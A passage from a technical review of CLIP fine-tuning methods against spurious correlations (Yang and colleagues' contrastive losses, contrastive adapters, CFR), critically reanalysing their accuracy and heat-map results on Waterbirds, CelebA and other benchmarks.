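Yang and colleagues compare their method with three other ways of training the same two models. Plain contrastive fine-tuning uses only the original CLIP loss and pairs each image with a template that contains its class name. ERM and Group DRO minimize a classification loss. Every method, including the language version, uses validation group labels to decide when to stop training.

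| Method | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 90.8% | 44.9% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Plain contrastive fine-tuning | 81.3% | 77.1% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| ERM | 93.5% | 54.4% | 96.8% | 58.1% |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| Language version | 84.7% | 77.5% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
| Image version | 83.2% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 90.5% |

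In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report worst-group accuracy gains over ERM of 23% on ResNet-50 and 32% on the ViT, with the same average accuracy. The gains are in percentage points (77.5 against 54.4, and 90.5 against 58.1). The claim about average accuracy holds for the ViT but not for ResNet-50, where the language version's average is 8.8 points below ERM's and the image version's is 10.3 points below. Both versions have a lower average than CLIP had before fine-tuning.

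ERM is a weak baseline here. Plain contrastive fine-tuning, which uses no information about backgrounds, reaches a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% on ResNet-50 and 89.7% on the ViT. The new losses add 0.4 points on ResNet-50, or about nine of the 2,255 landbirds on water. On the ViT, the language version adds nothing and the image version adds 0.8 points, or about five of the 642 waterbirds on land. The table has no error bars, and differences this small could easily come from the random seed. Nearly all of the improvement over ERM therefore comes from keeping CLIP's own loss. On ResNet-50, the method also improves average accuracy over plain fine-tuning, by 3.4 points in the language version and 1.9 in the image version.

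The averages contain some further information about how far each ResNet-50 model depends on the background. The worst group is landbirds on water throughout, according to Yang and colleagues, so its accuracy is known. The waterbirds' accuracy must lie somewhere between that figure and 100%. Putting both limits into the formula for the adjusted average gives a range for landbirds on land:

| ResNet-50 model | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Gap (points) |
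|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 44.9% | 93.4% | 48.5 |
| ERM | 54.4% | 93.5% to 100% | 39.1 or more |
| Plain contrastive fine-tuning | 77.1% | 77.1% to 82.9% | 5.8 or less |
| Language version | 77.5% | 80.2% to 87.4% | 2.7 to 9.9 |
| Image version | 77.5% | 78.2% to 85.3% | 0.7 to 7.8 |

ERM leaves most of the original gap. Plain contrastive fine-tuning closes nearly all of it but misclassifies many more landbirds on land, which make up 73% of the weight in the average. The two versions of the method increase these errors by a similar amount. These numbers give no evidence that naming the background made decisions on landbirds less dependent on it.

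### Where the model looks

Yang and colleagues put more weight on a different result. They want a model to be right for the right reasons, and so they check whether its heat maps fall on the bird. For class *y*, let *M*_y be the GradCAM map, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and let *B* be 1 inside the box around the bird and 0 outside it. A soft version of the usual overlap score compares the two:

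$$
\text{IoU}(M_y,B)=\frac{\sum_{j,k}\min(M_{y,jk},\,B_{jk})}{\sum_{j,k}\max(M_{y,jk},\,B_{jk})}
$$

The usual score depends heavily on the threshold chosen to decide which pixels count as highlighted, whereas this version needs no threshold. Suppose the box covers 20 cells of a coarse grid. The map has the value 0.8 in 15 of those cells, 0.2 in 20 cells outside the box, and 0 elsewhere. The minima add up to 12 and the maxima to 24, so the IoU is 0.5.

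A map for the wrong class might cover the bird just as well, so the final score, adjusted intersection-over-union or AIoU, sets the true class against its strongest rival:

$$
\text{AIoU}=\frac{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)}{\text{IoU}(M_y,B)+\max_{y'\neq y}\text{IoU}(M_{y'},B)}
$$

If the rival's map has an IoU of 0.3, the AIoU in the example is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. These are the results on Waterbirds:

| Method | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
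|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 0.507 | 0.479 | 0.579 | 0.551 |
| Plain contrastive fine-tuning | 0.510 | 0.128 | 0.687 | 0.697 |
| ERM | 0.514 | 0.139 | 0.636 | 0.680 |
| Group DRO | 0.509 | 0.274 | 0.669 | 0.644 |
| Language version | 0.628 | 0.499 | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| Image version | 0.654 | 0.587 | 0.716 | 0.709 |

"Worst group" here means the group with the lowest accuracy, which need not have the lowest AIoU. On ResNet-50, plain fine-tuning and the image version have almost the same worst-group accuracy, but their AIoU scores are 0.128 and 0.587. On the ViT, the method gains only 0.01 to 0.03 over plain fine-tuning. That may be partly because the ViT's trained matrix comes after the frozen encoder has pooled the image into one vector.

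The scores for the separate groups on ResNet-50 make the result easier to interpret, and somewhat less impressive.

| Method | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.541 | 0.537 |
| Plain contrastive fine-tuning | 0.098 | 0.128 | 0.929 | 0.885 |
| ERM | 0.187 | 0.139 | 0.920 | 0.919 |
| Group DRO | 0.219 | 0.274 | 0.800 | 0.741 |
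| Language version | 0.460 | 0.499 | 0.788 | 0.764 |
| Image version | 0.601 | 0.587 | 0.714 | 0.715 |

(The average is the plain mean of the four groups. ERM's scores have a mean of 0.541 where the main table has 0.514, so two digits have probably changed places.)

After plain fine-tuning, AIoU is very high for waterbirds and very low for landbirds, and the background hardly affects it. With only two classes, each class's map is compared only with the other's, so if the "waterbird" map covers the bird nine times as well as the "landbird" map on every image, all waterbirds score 0.9 and all landbirds score 0.1. A model could produce such maps by detecting waterbird features on the bird and predicting "landbird" when there are none, which is a good way to classify birds and doesn't use the background. The small gap between landbirds on land and landbirds on water suggests, but doesn't prove,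 that plain fine-tuning produced a model of this kind.

AIoU also doesn't measure how well a map covers the bird in absolute terms. Two maps that both miss it almost entirely, with IoUs of 0.05 and 0.03, give the same 0.625 as the good maps in the example. A high score is therefore evidence only that the true class's map overlaps the bird more than the other class's map does. The image version is the only ResNet-50 model in the table that scores above 0.5 for all four groups, which means that the evidence for each class lies on birds of that class. The language version scores just below 0.5 for both groups of landbirds.

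### Which of the losses matter

Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with other combinations of the losses, each time together with the CLIP loss:

| Added losses | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average AIoU | Worst-group AIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 81.3% | 77.1% | 0.510 | 0.128 |
| *L*_lc, *L*_vc, *L*_vs, *L*_ls | 86.9% | 78.2% | 0.550 | 0.281 |
| *L*_lc, *L*_vc, *L*_vs (image version) | 83.2% | 77.5% | 0.654 | 0.587 |
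| *L*_lc, *L*_vc, *L*_ls (language version) | 84.7% | 77.5% | 0.628 | 0.499 |
| *L*_lc, *L*_vs | 83.8% | 72.0% | 0.525 | 0.310 |
| *L*_lc, *L*_ls | 88.0% | 75.1% | 0.608 | 0.493 |
| *L*_vc, *L*_vs | 86.8% | 76.1% | 0.609 | 0.461 |

Using all four losses together gives the best worst-group accuracy and a better average than either main version, but AIoU drops sharply. Without *L*_vc, the loss that pulls images of the same class together, worst-group accuracy falls to 72.0% with the spurious image loss and 75.1% with the spurious language loss, both below plain fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues conclude that separating the attributes must be combined with separating the classes. The drop to 72.0% would also be expected if *L*_vs grouped images by attribute alone and so pulled gulls among trees towards landbirds. But the drop does not settle how *L*_vs groups images, since the other grouping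 also pushes waterbirds on different backgrounds apart.

The table has no row with *L*_lc and *L*_vc but no spurious loss, so it cannot separate the effect of naming the background from the effect of adding two more class losses. The rise in worst-group AIoU from 0.128 to 0.499 or 0.587 might come mostly from the class losses.

### The pacifier and the can opener

For the pacifier, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the training images of two ImageNet classes, baby pacifier and water bottle.

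| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average AIoU | Worst-group AIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 73.7% | 30.8% | 0.651 | 0.380 |
| ERM | 94.9% | 96.2% | 0.661 | 0.454 |
| Language version | 94.9% | 96.2% | 0.720 | 0.645 |
| Group DRO | 89.6% | 93.1% | 0.661 | 0.568 |
| Plain contrastive fine-tuning | 94.1% | 91.7% | 0.650 | 0.571 |

ERM exactly matches the language version on both measures of accuracy, but the language version again has the better AIoU. The published heat maps are consistent with this, since the other methods' maps often centre on the baby's face, unlike those of the language version.

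The accuracies should be read with some caution. In three of the five rows, the worst-group figure is higher than the average, which is impossible if the average covers the same groups. The second column must therefore contain something other than the minimum. The test set is also tiny. The scores of 30.8% and 96.2% fit 8 and 25 correct answers out of 26, so one image changes the score by almost four points. Yang and colleagues attribute the 30.8% to the validation set, but it appears here as the test result. If the same 50 images per class were also used to decide when to stop training, all the trained models' scores are somewhat too high.

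A group of 26 would suggest why ERM performs well. If about half of the pacifier images show no baby, these images are not a minority group, and ordinary training includes plenty of them. CLIP would have learned the correlation in pretraining, and any reasonable fine-tuning on the two classes could correct it. The experiment does not show how such training affects the other 998 ImageNet classes, which a real user would presumably still need.

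The can opener went worse. Here the second class was letter opener.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Average AIoU | Worst-group AIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | 86.4% | 75.0% | 0.568 | 0.464 |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 76.0% | 0.426 | 0.205 |
| Image version | 75.7% | 72.0% | 0.612 | 0.356 |
| ERM | 80.1% | 68.0% | 0.436 | 0.295 |
| Plain contrastive fine-tuning | 76.8% | 68.0% | 0.561 | 0.339 |
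| Language version | 73.9% | 68.0% | 0.585 | 0.344 |

Every kind of fine-tuning lowered average accuracy, and the language version lowered it most, by 12.5 points. Only Group DRO improved on the original worst-group accuracy, by one point. The trained models' worst-group scores are all multiples of 4%, as expected if the group had 25 images, so the image version's lead over the language version may be just one more correctly classified image.

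Yang and colleagues offer several reasons for the difficulty with can openers. Can openers come in many designs, and the training set may hold too few examples of the unusual ones. CLIP sometimes recognized these only because a can was in the picture, and once training weakens that cue, nothing replaces it. Errors in ImageNet's labels also contribute. The attribute is hard to separate from the object because cans and can openers have similar shiny metal parts. A model that relies less on the can may also start relying on another irrelevant part of the image. These explanations are plausible, but none was tested in a separate experiment. They imply that the method needs an attribute that looks different from the object, and images that are sufficient to teach the core feature.

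### Later comparisons

Phan and colleagues compare their method with that of Yang and colleagues on the same two CLIP models. They copied the earlier figures instead of rerunning the training, so their table does not replicate those results, but it shows how much room for improvement there was. Their method requires group labels on the training images. At every step it chooses weights for the four group losses so that the update helps the groups with high loss and brings the losses closer together. It can train the same projection layers as before, or only a prompt, in which 16 learned vectors replace words such as "this is a photo of a".

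| Method | Trained part | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, image version | projection | 83.2% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
| Phan and colleagues | projection | 85.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| Phan and colleagues | prompt | 81.8% | 79.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | prompt | 81.0% | 76.7% | 95.8% | 90.5% |
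| ERM | prompt | 85.7% | 64.6% | 97.4% | 84.3% |

With the same trained layers and labels, balancing the groups raises worst-group accuracy by 5.3 points for ResNet-50 and 2.4 points for the ViT, although the ViT's average accuracy drops by 2.9 points. Contrastive adapters, which do not change CLIP's own weights, reach 82.5% on ResNet-50 but only 85.3% on the ViT.

The last row matters most for judging the original claim. ERM on the ViT has a worst-group accuracy of 58.1% when it trains the projection and 84.3% when it trains the prompt. Against this second ERM baseline, the image version's lead shrinks from 32 points to 6 on the ViT and from 23 to 13 on ResNet-50. The two ERM runs also differ in who tuned them, but a lead that depends so much on the baseline is not a good measure of the method.

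Varma and colleagues ran the losses themselves on photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, where they had introduced a correlation between two objects. Their training data had captions but no class or group labels, so they inferred both, apparently using RaVL's own detection step for the groups. The results below are averaged separately over the 192 models for which more than 60% of that step's top ten regions were correct and the 106 for which more than 80% were.

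| Training method | Average, 192 models | Worst group, 192 models | Average, 106 models | Worst group, 106 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 64.0% | 31.4% | 64.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuning with upsampling | 66.6% | 37.8% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| Group DRO with a contrastive loss | 69.1% | 33.7% | 68.8% | 31.1% |
| Losses of Yang and colleagues | 69.8% | 33.6% | 69.2% | 30.7% |

The losses raise average accuracy by about five points but leave worst-group accuracy roughly where it was with standard fine-tuning. Better detection of the planted object doesn't help. Upsampling, which shows the model some training examples more often than others, does better on the worst group by 4 and 7 points. The test comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, and using inferred groups puts losses that depend on them at a disadvantage. Group DRO has the same disadvantage and does no better.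 Still, the pattern agrees with the original Waterbirds table, where the spurious losses also added very little to plain contrastive fine-tuning.

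## Contrastive training on class labels alone

Unlike Yang and colleagues' method, two other methods work without naming the background. Contrastive adapters, which Zhang and Ré presented at NeurIPS in 2022, are trained with an added contrastive loss. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, by Chenyu You, Yifei Min and colleagues, describes contrastive feature recalibration (CFR), which retrains the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. Both methods need the class of every training image but not its group, and both use a classifier's mistakes to guess which images belong to a minority group.

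### Ordinary training on frozen embeddings

Zhang and Ré tested their ERM-trained probe and adapter for CLIP ResNet-50 on two datasets besides Waterbirds and CelebA. In CIFAR-10.02, the groups are the two sources of photographs. BREEDS Living-17 merges related animals into broader classes, such as gibbons and gorillas into apes, and each kind of animal is a group. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

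| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | BREEDS Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% (92.2%) | 74.0% (81.9%) | 6.0% (86.7%) | 39.1% (69.9%) |
| Linear probe | 7.9% (93.5%) | 11.9% (94.7%) | 53.3% (90.8%) | 51.3% (77.7%) |
| Adapter | 60.8% (96.0%) | 36.1% (94.2%) | 70.7% (94.0%) | 68.8% (86.0%) |

Training raises average accuracy in every column. It lowers worst-group accuracy only on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets with a spurious feature. Rarity alone does not seem to be enough to cause the drop, because worst-group accuracy still rises on CIFAR-10.02, where the smallest group is about a tenth the size of the largest. On CelebA, blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, so errors on them add little to the average loss that ERM minimizes.

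The introduction to the paper's first version attributes the 6.0% to CelebA, but the appendix matches the table. It lists 74.0% for CelebA and 6.0% for both Living-17 and Nonliving-26, a companion dataset of objects. The published introduction keeps the 6.0% but no longer ties it to CelebA, so the attribution was a mistake.

### Distance within a class

Zhang and Ré trace the errors to the way CLIP arranges the images. If zero-shot classification works for most of a class but fails for one group, that group must lie far from the class prompt, and probably far from the rest of its class as well. For two groups *g* and *h* of the same class, they measure the average distance between embeddings:

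$$
A(g,h)=\frac{1}{n_g n_h}\sum_{i\in g}\sum_{j\in h}\lVert f(u_i)-f(u_j)\rVert
$$

Here *f* is the adapter, or no transformation for plain CLIP. The measure comes from Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, a contrastive method for training whole networks. They proved that this distance limits how far a class's worst-group loss can exceed its average loss. The limit also depends on how sharply the network's output can change with small changes in its input, which is one reason to prefer a small adapter.

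Across several CLIP encoders, Zhang and Ré found higher worst-group accuracy where groups of the same class lay closer together. On CelebA, ordinary adapter training failed to bring them together. A simpler test points the same way. When they gave each test image the class of its nearest training image, worst-group accuracy was only 39.9% on Waterbirds and 19.4% on CelebA. (The rare groups also have few training images to be near to, so distance is not the only possible cause.)

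But the theorem holds in only one direction. Suppose an embedding had two coordinates, one for the bird and one for the background, each either +1 or −1. A waterbird on land would be as far from a waterbird on water as from a landbird on land, yet a classifier that used only the first coordinate would make no mistakes. An adapter that mapped every image to the same point would reduce the distance between groups to zero, but it would be useless. Bringing groups together helps if the classes stay apart, so training has to ensure both.

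### How contrastive adapters choose their pairs

The adapter's narrow middle has 128 numbers, and for ResNet-50 the adapter has 263,424 parameters in all. Training proceeds as follows:

1. CLIP embeds every training image once and predicts its class.
2. Each image that CLIP misclassifies becomes an anchor.
3. The positives are random images of the anchor's class that CLIP classifies correctly.
4. The negatives come from the other classes. The method finds the images most similar to the anchor and draws a random sample from them.
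5. The adapter takes one step on a contrastive loss over these images and one on an ordinary classification loss, and then repeats both with new batches.

If CLIP misclassifies a gull among trees as a landbird, the gull becomes an anchor. Its positives are mostly waterbirds on water, and its negatives should be mostly landbirds on land. The loss therefore pulls the gull towards birds with a different background and pushes it away from birds with the same one, without using background labels.

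Write *f* for the adapter's output scaled to length one, *P* for the positives and *M* for the negatives. The contrastive loss for an anchor *u* is

$$
\ell_{\text{con}}(u)=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}}{e^{f(u)\cdot f(p)/\tau}+\sum_{m\in M}e^{f(u)\cdot f(m)/\tau}}
$$

It works like Yang and colleagues' loss, except that each denominator contains only one positive, so the positives do not compete with each other.

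This loss compares images only with other images. If the adapter rotated all its outputs together, the loss would stay the same, but the class prompts would no longer match them. The classification loss prevents this by pulling each image towards the prompt for its class. It uses batches in which the images that CLIP got wrong appear as often as those it got right. Without the classification loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 83.7% to 60.7% for ResNet-50 and from 80.7% to 23.1% for ViT-B/32, with large differences between random seeds.

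CLIP's mistakes roughly identify the minority groups. If its accuracy on the training images equals the ResNet-50 test accuracies that Yang and colleagues measured, CLIP misclassifies about 440 training images. About 124 of these anchors (28%) belong to the two minority groups, which make up 5% of the training set. The other anchors are birds on matching backgrounds.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, however, Zhang and Ré replaced the zero-shot predictions with cluster assignments, dividing the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes. According to their appendix, they tried both methods and chose clustering because it had better worst-group accuracy on the validation data of both datasets. Clustering may have done better because the clusters follow the background. In You, Min and colleagues' plots of CLIP's Waterbirds embeddings, the images separate clearly by background but not by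 bird. If the clusters matched the backgrounds perfectly, the anchors would be exactly the 240 minority images.

The search for similar negatives also has no effect on Waterbirds. It is set to select the 4,096 most similar images from the other class, but the training set contains only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds. Every image of the other class qualifies, so the negatives are random.

### Nine benchmarks

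Zhang and Ré report that contrastive adapters raise worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot classification on nine benchmarks. They used CLIP ResNet-50 for the seven image benchmarks. The other two contain text, Amazon reviews and online comments from CivilComments, and use embeddings from the language model GPT-Neo.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Ordinary adapter | Contrastive adapter | Gain over ordinary adapter |
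|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.6% | 60.8% | 83.7% | +22.9 |
| CelebA | 74.0% | 36.1% | 90.0% | +53.9 |
| BREEDS Living-17 | 6.0% | 70.7% | 62.0% | −8.7 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26 | 6.0% | 61.3% | 55.3% | −6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | 31.4% | 68.2% | 59.7% | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1% | 68.8% | 60.7% | −8.1 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 10.5% | 41.3% | 39.2% | −2.1 |
| Amazon | 79.4% | 87.2% | 87.9% | +0.7 |
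| CivilComments | 16.0% | 32.1% | 50.1% | +18.0 |

The 56.0-point gain over zero-shot classification is on Living-17, where an ordinary adapter gains even more. Zero-shot classification is an easy baseline for a method that trains on thousands of labelled images. The contrastive adapter clearly outperforms the ordinary one on three benchmarks, the only three in which a spurious attribute defines the groups. (In CivilComments, the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity.) Zhang and Ré recommend their method for spurious correlations and say that ordinary adapters do better on balanced groups.

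Even on CivilComments, where the contrastive adapter improves worst-group accuracy, it reaches only 50.1%, about what random guessing would give in any group when the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic. Its average accuracy is 54.2%, down from 74.8% without training.

The zero-shot score for Waterbirds is also uncertain, since the appendix gives 49.8% instead of 36.6%. The main table lists 49.8% for WiSE-FT, which blends the weights of the zero-shot classifier with those of a trained probe. Zhang and Ré write that no blend beat zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, so the 49.8% is probably the zero-shot score itself, perhaps with a different prompt. Measured from 49.8%, the contrastive adapter's gain is still large, at 33.9 points instead of 47.1.

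The published version separates the contrastive loss from the selection of hard examples. "Hard sampling" means using CLIP's mistakes to choose which images to emphasize in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | BREEDS Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8% | 36.1% | 70.7% | 68.8% |
| Hard sampling only | 56.3% | 84.5% | 58.7% | 58.5% |
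| Contrastive loss only | 75.2% | 51.4% | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Both | 83.7% | 90.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% |

On CelebA, hard sampling alone accounts for 48 of the 54 points, so most of the improvement there comes from showing the rare images more often, which doesn't require pulling the groups together. On Waterbirds, hard sampling alone lowers the score, and the contrastive loss is essential. Distance within a class explains the Waterbirds result better than the CelebA result. Hard sampling and the contrastive loss both do harm when there is no spurious feature.

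### Recalibrating CLIP's last layer

CFR follows a similar recipe but takes its mistakes from a different model. You, Min and colleagues first train the last layer of the image encoder by ERM on the class labels. The training images that this tuned model still misclassifies form the calibration set, and each of them serves as an anchor. (Their introduction says that CLIP without training makes the selection, but the method section and the detailed account in the appendix both describe the tuned model.)

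Using a trained model to find anchors is risky, since it may fit the rare images and leave no errors to collect. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), classifiers for blond hair reached 100% accuracy on every training group but only 38.2% on the worst test group. Such a model would supply no anchors. CFR avoids this only if its first-stage model is too weak, or stops training too early, to fit the rare images. You, Min and colleagues call their calibration set relatively small but do not give its size.

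For each anchor, CFR draws 16 positives from the images of the same class that the tuned model classifies correctly. It adds the centre of the class, *c*_y, as another positive and updates it as training goes on:

$$
c_y \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,c_y+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} f(p)
$$

A running estimate takes less compute than recalculating the mean of the whole class after every update, and restricting it to correctly classified images excludes those whose embeddings are misplaced. The 16 negatives are images from other classes, either chosen at random or nearest to the anchor within a batch. Random negatives did slightly better on Waterbirds, by 0.3 points on ResNet-50 and 0.7 on ViT-L/14.

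The loss on the anchors, *L*_cal, has the same form as that of Zhang and Ré. A second loss covers the whole training set, because training on a small calibration set alone could overfit:

$$
L=\lambda\sum_{x\in D_{\text{cal}}}L_{\text{cal}}(x)+\sum_{x\in D_{\text{all}}}L_{\text{CS}}(x),\qquad
L_{\text{CS}}(x)=-\sum_{p}\cos(u,u_p)+\sum_{j}\cos(u,u_j)
$$

In *L*_CS, *u* is the embedding of image *x*, the *u*_p are embeddings of images in the same class, and the *u*_j are embeddings of images in other classes. The explanation under the printed formula has "group" instead of "class", which must be a mistake because the method has no group labels. On ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy is 76.9% with *L*_CS and 69.7% without it. On the ViT, *L*_CS adds only 1.2 points.

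Neither term uses the class prompts. Contrastive adapters, which start from random weights, became unreliable without a loss that tied them to the prompts. CFR presumably stays aligned with the text without such a loss because it starts from a trained layer and changes it slowly, at a learning rate of 0.00001.

The trained part appears to be the same image-side layer that Yang and colleagues train, which is a single matrix for ViT-L/14 and the attention-pooling layer for ResNet-50. Everything before that layer stays frozen, as does the text encoder. The pooling layer has 56 times as many parameters as a contrastive adapter.

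### CFR's scores

You, Min and colleagues tested CFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and three further datasets. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, grouped by race, sex and whether the X-ray shows illness. MetaShift contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits, with colour as a misleading cue. The scores below are for the version with the class centre and random negatives. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The ViT is ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images.

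| Dataset | Encoder | CLIP without training | ERM | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 44.9% (90.8%) | 45.6% (94.1%) | 76.9% (77.6%) |
| | ViT | 54.4% (93.5%) | 57.9% (97.6%) | 88.2% (96.8%) |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 65.8% (80.7%) | 52.8% (93.9%) | 73.7% (81.1%) |
| | ViT | 70.6% (85.0%) | 23.3% (94.3%) | 84.8% (87.8%) |
| CheXpert | ResNet-50 | 0.0% (80.4%) | 18.5% (90.0%) | 54.4% (62.8%) |
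| | ViT | 0.0% (90.0%) | 14.1% (90.5%) | 64.1% (73.5%) |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | 79.5% (91.7%) | 73.9% (90.1%) | 81.5% (89.5%) |
| | ViT | 89.3% (97.1%) | 89.2% (97.4%) | 93.7% (95.5%) |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 6.0% (52.1%) | 0.0% (20.6%) | 45.9% (71.6%) |
| | ViT | 39.1% (71.3%) | 52.4% (97.8%) | 76.9% (90.4%) |

CFR has the best worst-group accuracy in every row, but its effect on average accuracy varies. On Waterbirds, the ViT gains 34 points on the worst group and 3 on average. ResNet-50 gains 32 points on the worst group but loses 13 on average, which means about 224 errors per thousand instead of 92 on new images with the training set's mixture of groups. Its worst-group and average accuracies are so close that its accuracy on landbirds on land, the largest group, can hardly be above 78%, compared with 93% for CLIP before training.

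The worst-group scores of 0% on CheXpert have more to do with class imbalance than with race or sex. About 90% of the X-rays show illness, so a model that always predicts illness scores about 90% on average and 0% on healthy patients of every race and sex. CLIP's ViT does almost exactly this. CFR on ResNet-50 does little better than random guessing in the worst group. On MetaShift, the smallest test group has 65 images, so if that is the worst group, the two-point gain on ResNet-50 amounts to about one more cat image classified correctly.

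You, Min and colleagues use no group labels in the training losses. Despite the "without Annotations" in their subtitle, they need group labels on the validation set to select the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy, as Zhang and Ré do. The ResNet-50 score on Waterbirds also seems sensitive to hyperparameters. It drops from 76.9% to between 72.4% and 73.8% with 8 or 32 positives or negatives instead of 16, and it varies without a pattern between 73.8% and 76.9% as λ goes from 0.1 to 5. The reported setting scores highest in both comparisons, so some of its lead is probably luck.

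In the same experiments, contrastive adapters on ResNet-50 reached only 69.9% on Waterbirds and 64.0% on CelebA, whereas Zhang and Ré had reported 83.7% and 90.0%. You, Min and colleagues trained every method at CFR's learning rate, a hundred times lower than the one Zhang and Ré used, so the adapters, which start from random weights, may well have been undertrained. Compared with the original figures, CFR is behind on ResNet-50 by 7 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA, and about level on the ViT.

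### Do frozen embeddings hold enough information?

Zhang and Ré conclude that CLIP's embeddings often already contain the information needed to classify every group, and that the difficulty is extracting it. This reasoning is sound within limits, because an adapter receives only a test image's embedding. If it classifies at least 83.7% of each Waterbirds group correctly, where guessing would give 50%, the embeddings must contain information that separates waterbirds from landbirds on either background.

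Zero-shot scores are a poor guide to how much information is there. These are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for five CLIP encoders:

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.6% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 33.6% | 82.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.0% | 80.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.0% | 83.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 86.9% |

The encoder with the lowest score before training has the highest one afterwards, and the encoder with the highest has the lowest.

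On CelebA, even a linear classifier can extract much of the information needed to classify the worst group. The trained probe scores 11.9% on that group and the zero-shot classifier 74.0%, but WiSE-FT's blend of the two reaches 85.6%. That blend is itself a linear classifier on the same embeddings, so the probe failed because of its ERM training. There is also evidence from zero-shot classification. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), removing background concepts from ViT-B/32 embeddings improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

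CFR's ResNet-50 results cannot support the claim, because CFR works on the feature map before CLIP condenses it into an embedding, and so may use details that the embedding loses.

The evidence for "every group" in general is much weaker. No method that Zhang and Ré tried on the satellite images exceeded 41.3% accuracy on the worst group. They acknowledge that embeddings may lack the necessary information when a task is very different from the pretraining data. Even on Waterbirds, the best method in their comparison that retrained an entire ResNet-50 reached 89.0%, about 5 points more than their adapter on CLIP ResNet-50. *FairerCLIP* (2024) attributes its weaker results on CLIP ResNet-50 to features that contain less information about the class than those of ViT-L/14.

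A low score does not prove that the information is missing, either. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) describes a case where a linear probe could not predict a patient's race from the embeddings but a small nonlinear network could. The paper also warns that a model may not use an attribute that its embeddings contain.

### When a group is missing from training

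In all of Zhang and Ré's experiments, every group appears in the training, validation and test data. The closest they come to testing a missing group is a version of Waterbirds with only 100 training images, one of which shows a waterbird on land. The contrastive adapter scored about 21 points above zero-shot classification, while SSA, which had reached 89.0% on the full dataset, scored about 18 points below it. The adapter's result is impressive for a single example, but its settings and stopping point still depended on validation data with group labels. If Zhang and Ré kept the usual validation set, it contained far more waterbirds on land than the training set did.

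If the training set had no waterbirds on land, the method would lose the pairs it depends on. The waterbird anchors would all be birds on water that CLIP misclassified for some other reason, and pulling them towards other waterbirds on water would teach the adapter nothing about land. The landbirds on water could still help, since they show that water does not always mean a waterbird. Neither paper tests whether that carries over to waterbirds on land.

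If both minority groups were missing, bird and background would match in every training image. A model could then minimize either contrastive loss by separating the backgrounds, and the class labels would not favor the bird over the background. Any preference between them would have to come from CLIP's pretraining or from a person specifying which one to ignore. Validation data missing the same groups would not reveal the problem, because it would contain no images from the worst group.

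## Finding minority images by removing the class from the features

A network can learn to recognize birds even if its training set has no minority groups. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They then tested the networks on ordinary test images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

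| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst class, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks started from ImageNet weights, so they had seen birds before. Still, the low scores in the first column come from the final layer giving too much weight to the background, not from an inability to recognize the bird. Project-Probe-Aggregate, a CVPR 2025 method for frozen CLIP embeddings, relies on this finding and on an older way of guessing which images belong to a minority group.

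### Retraining the last layer, and training twice

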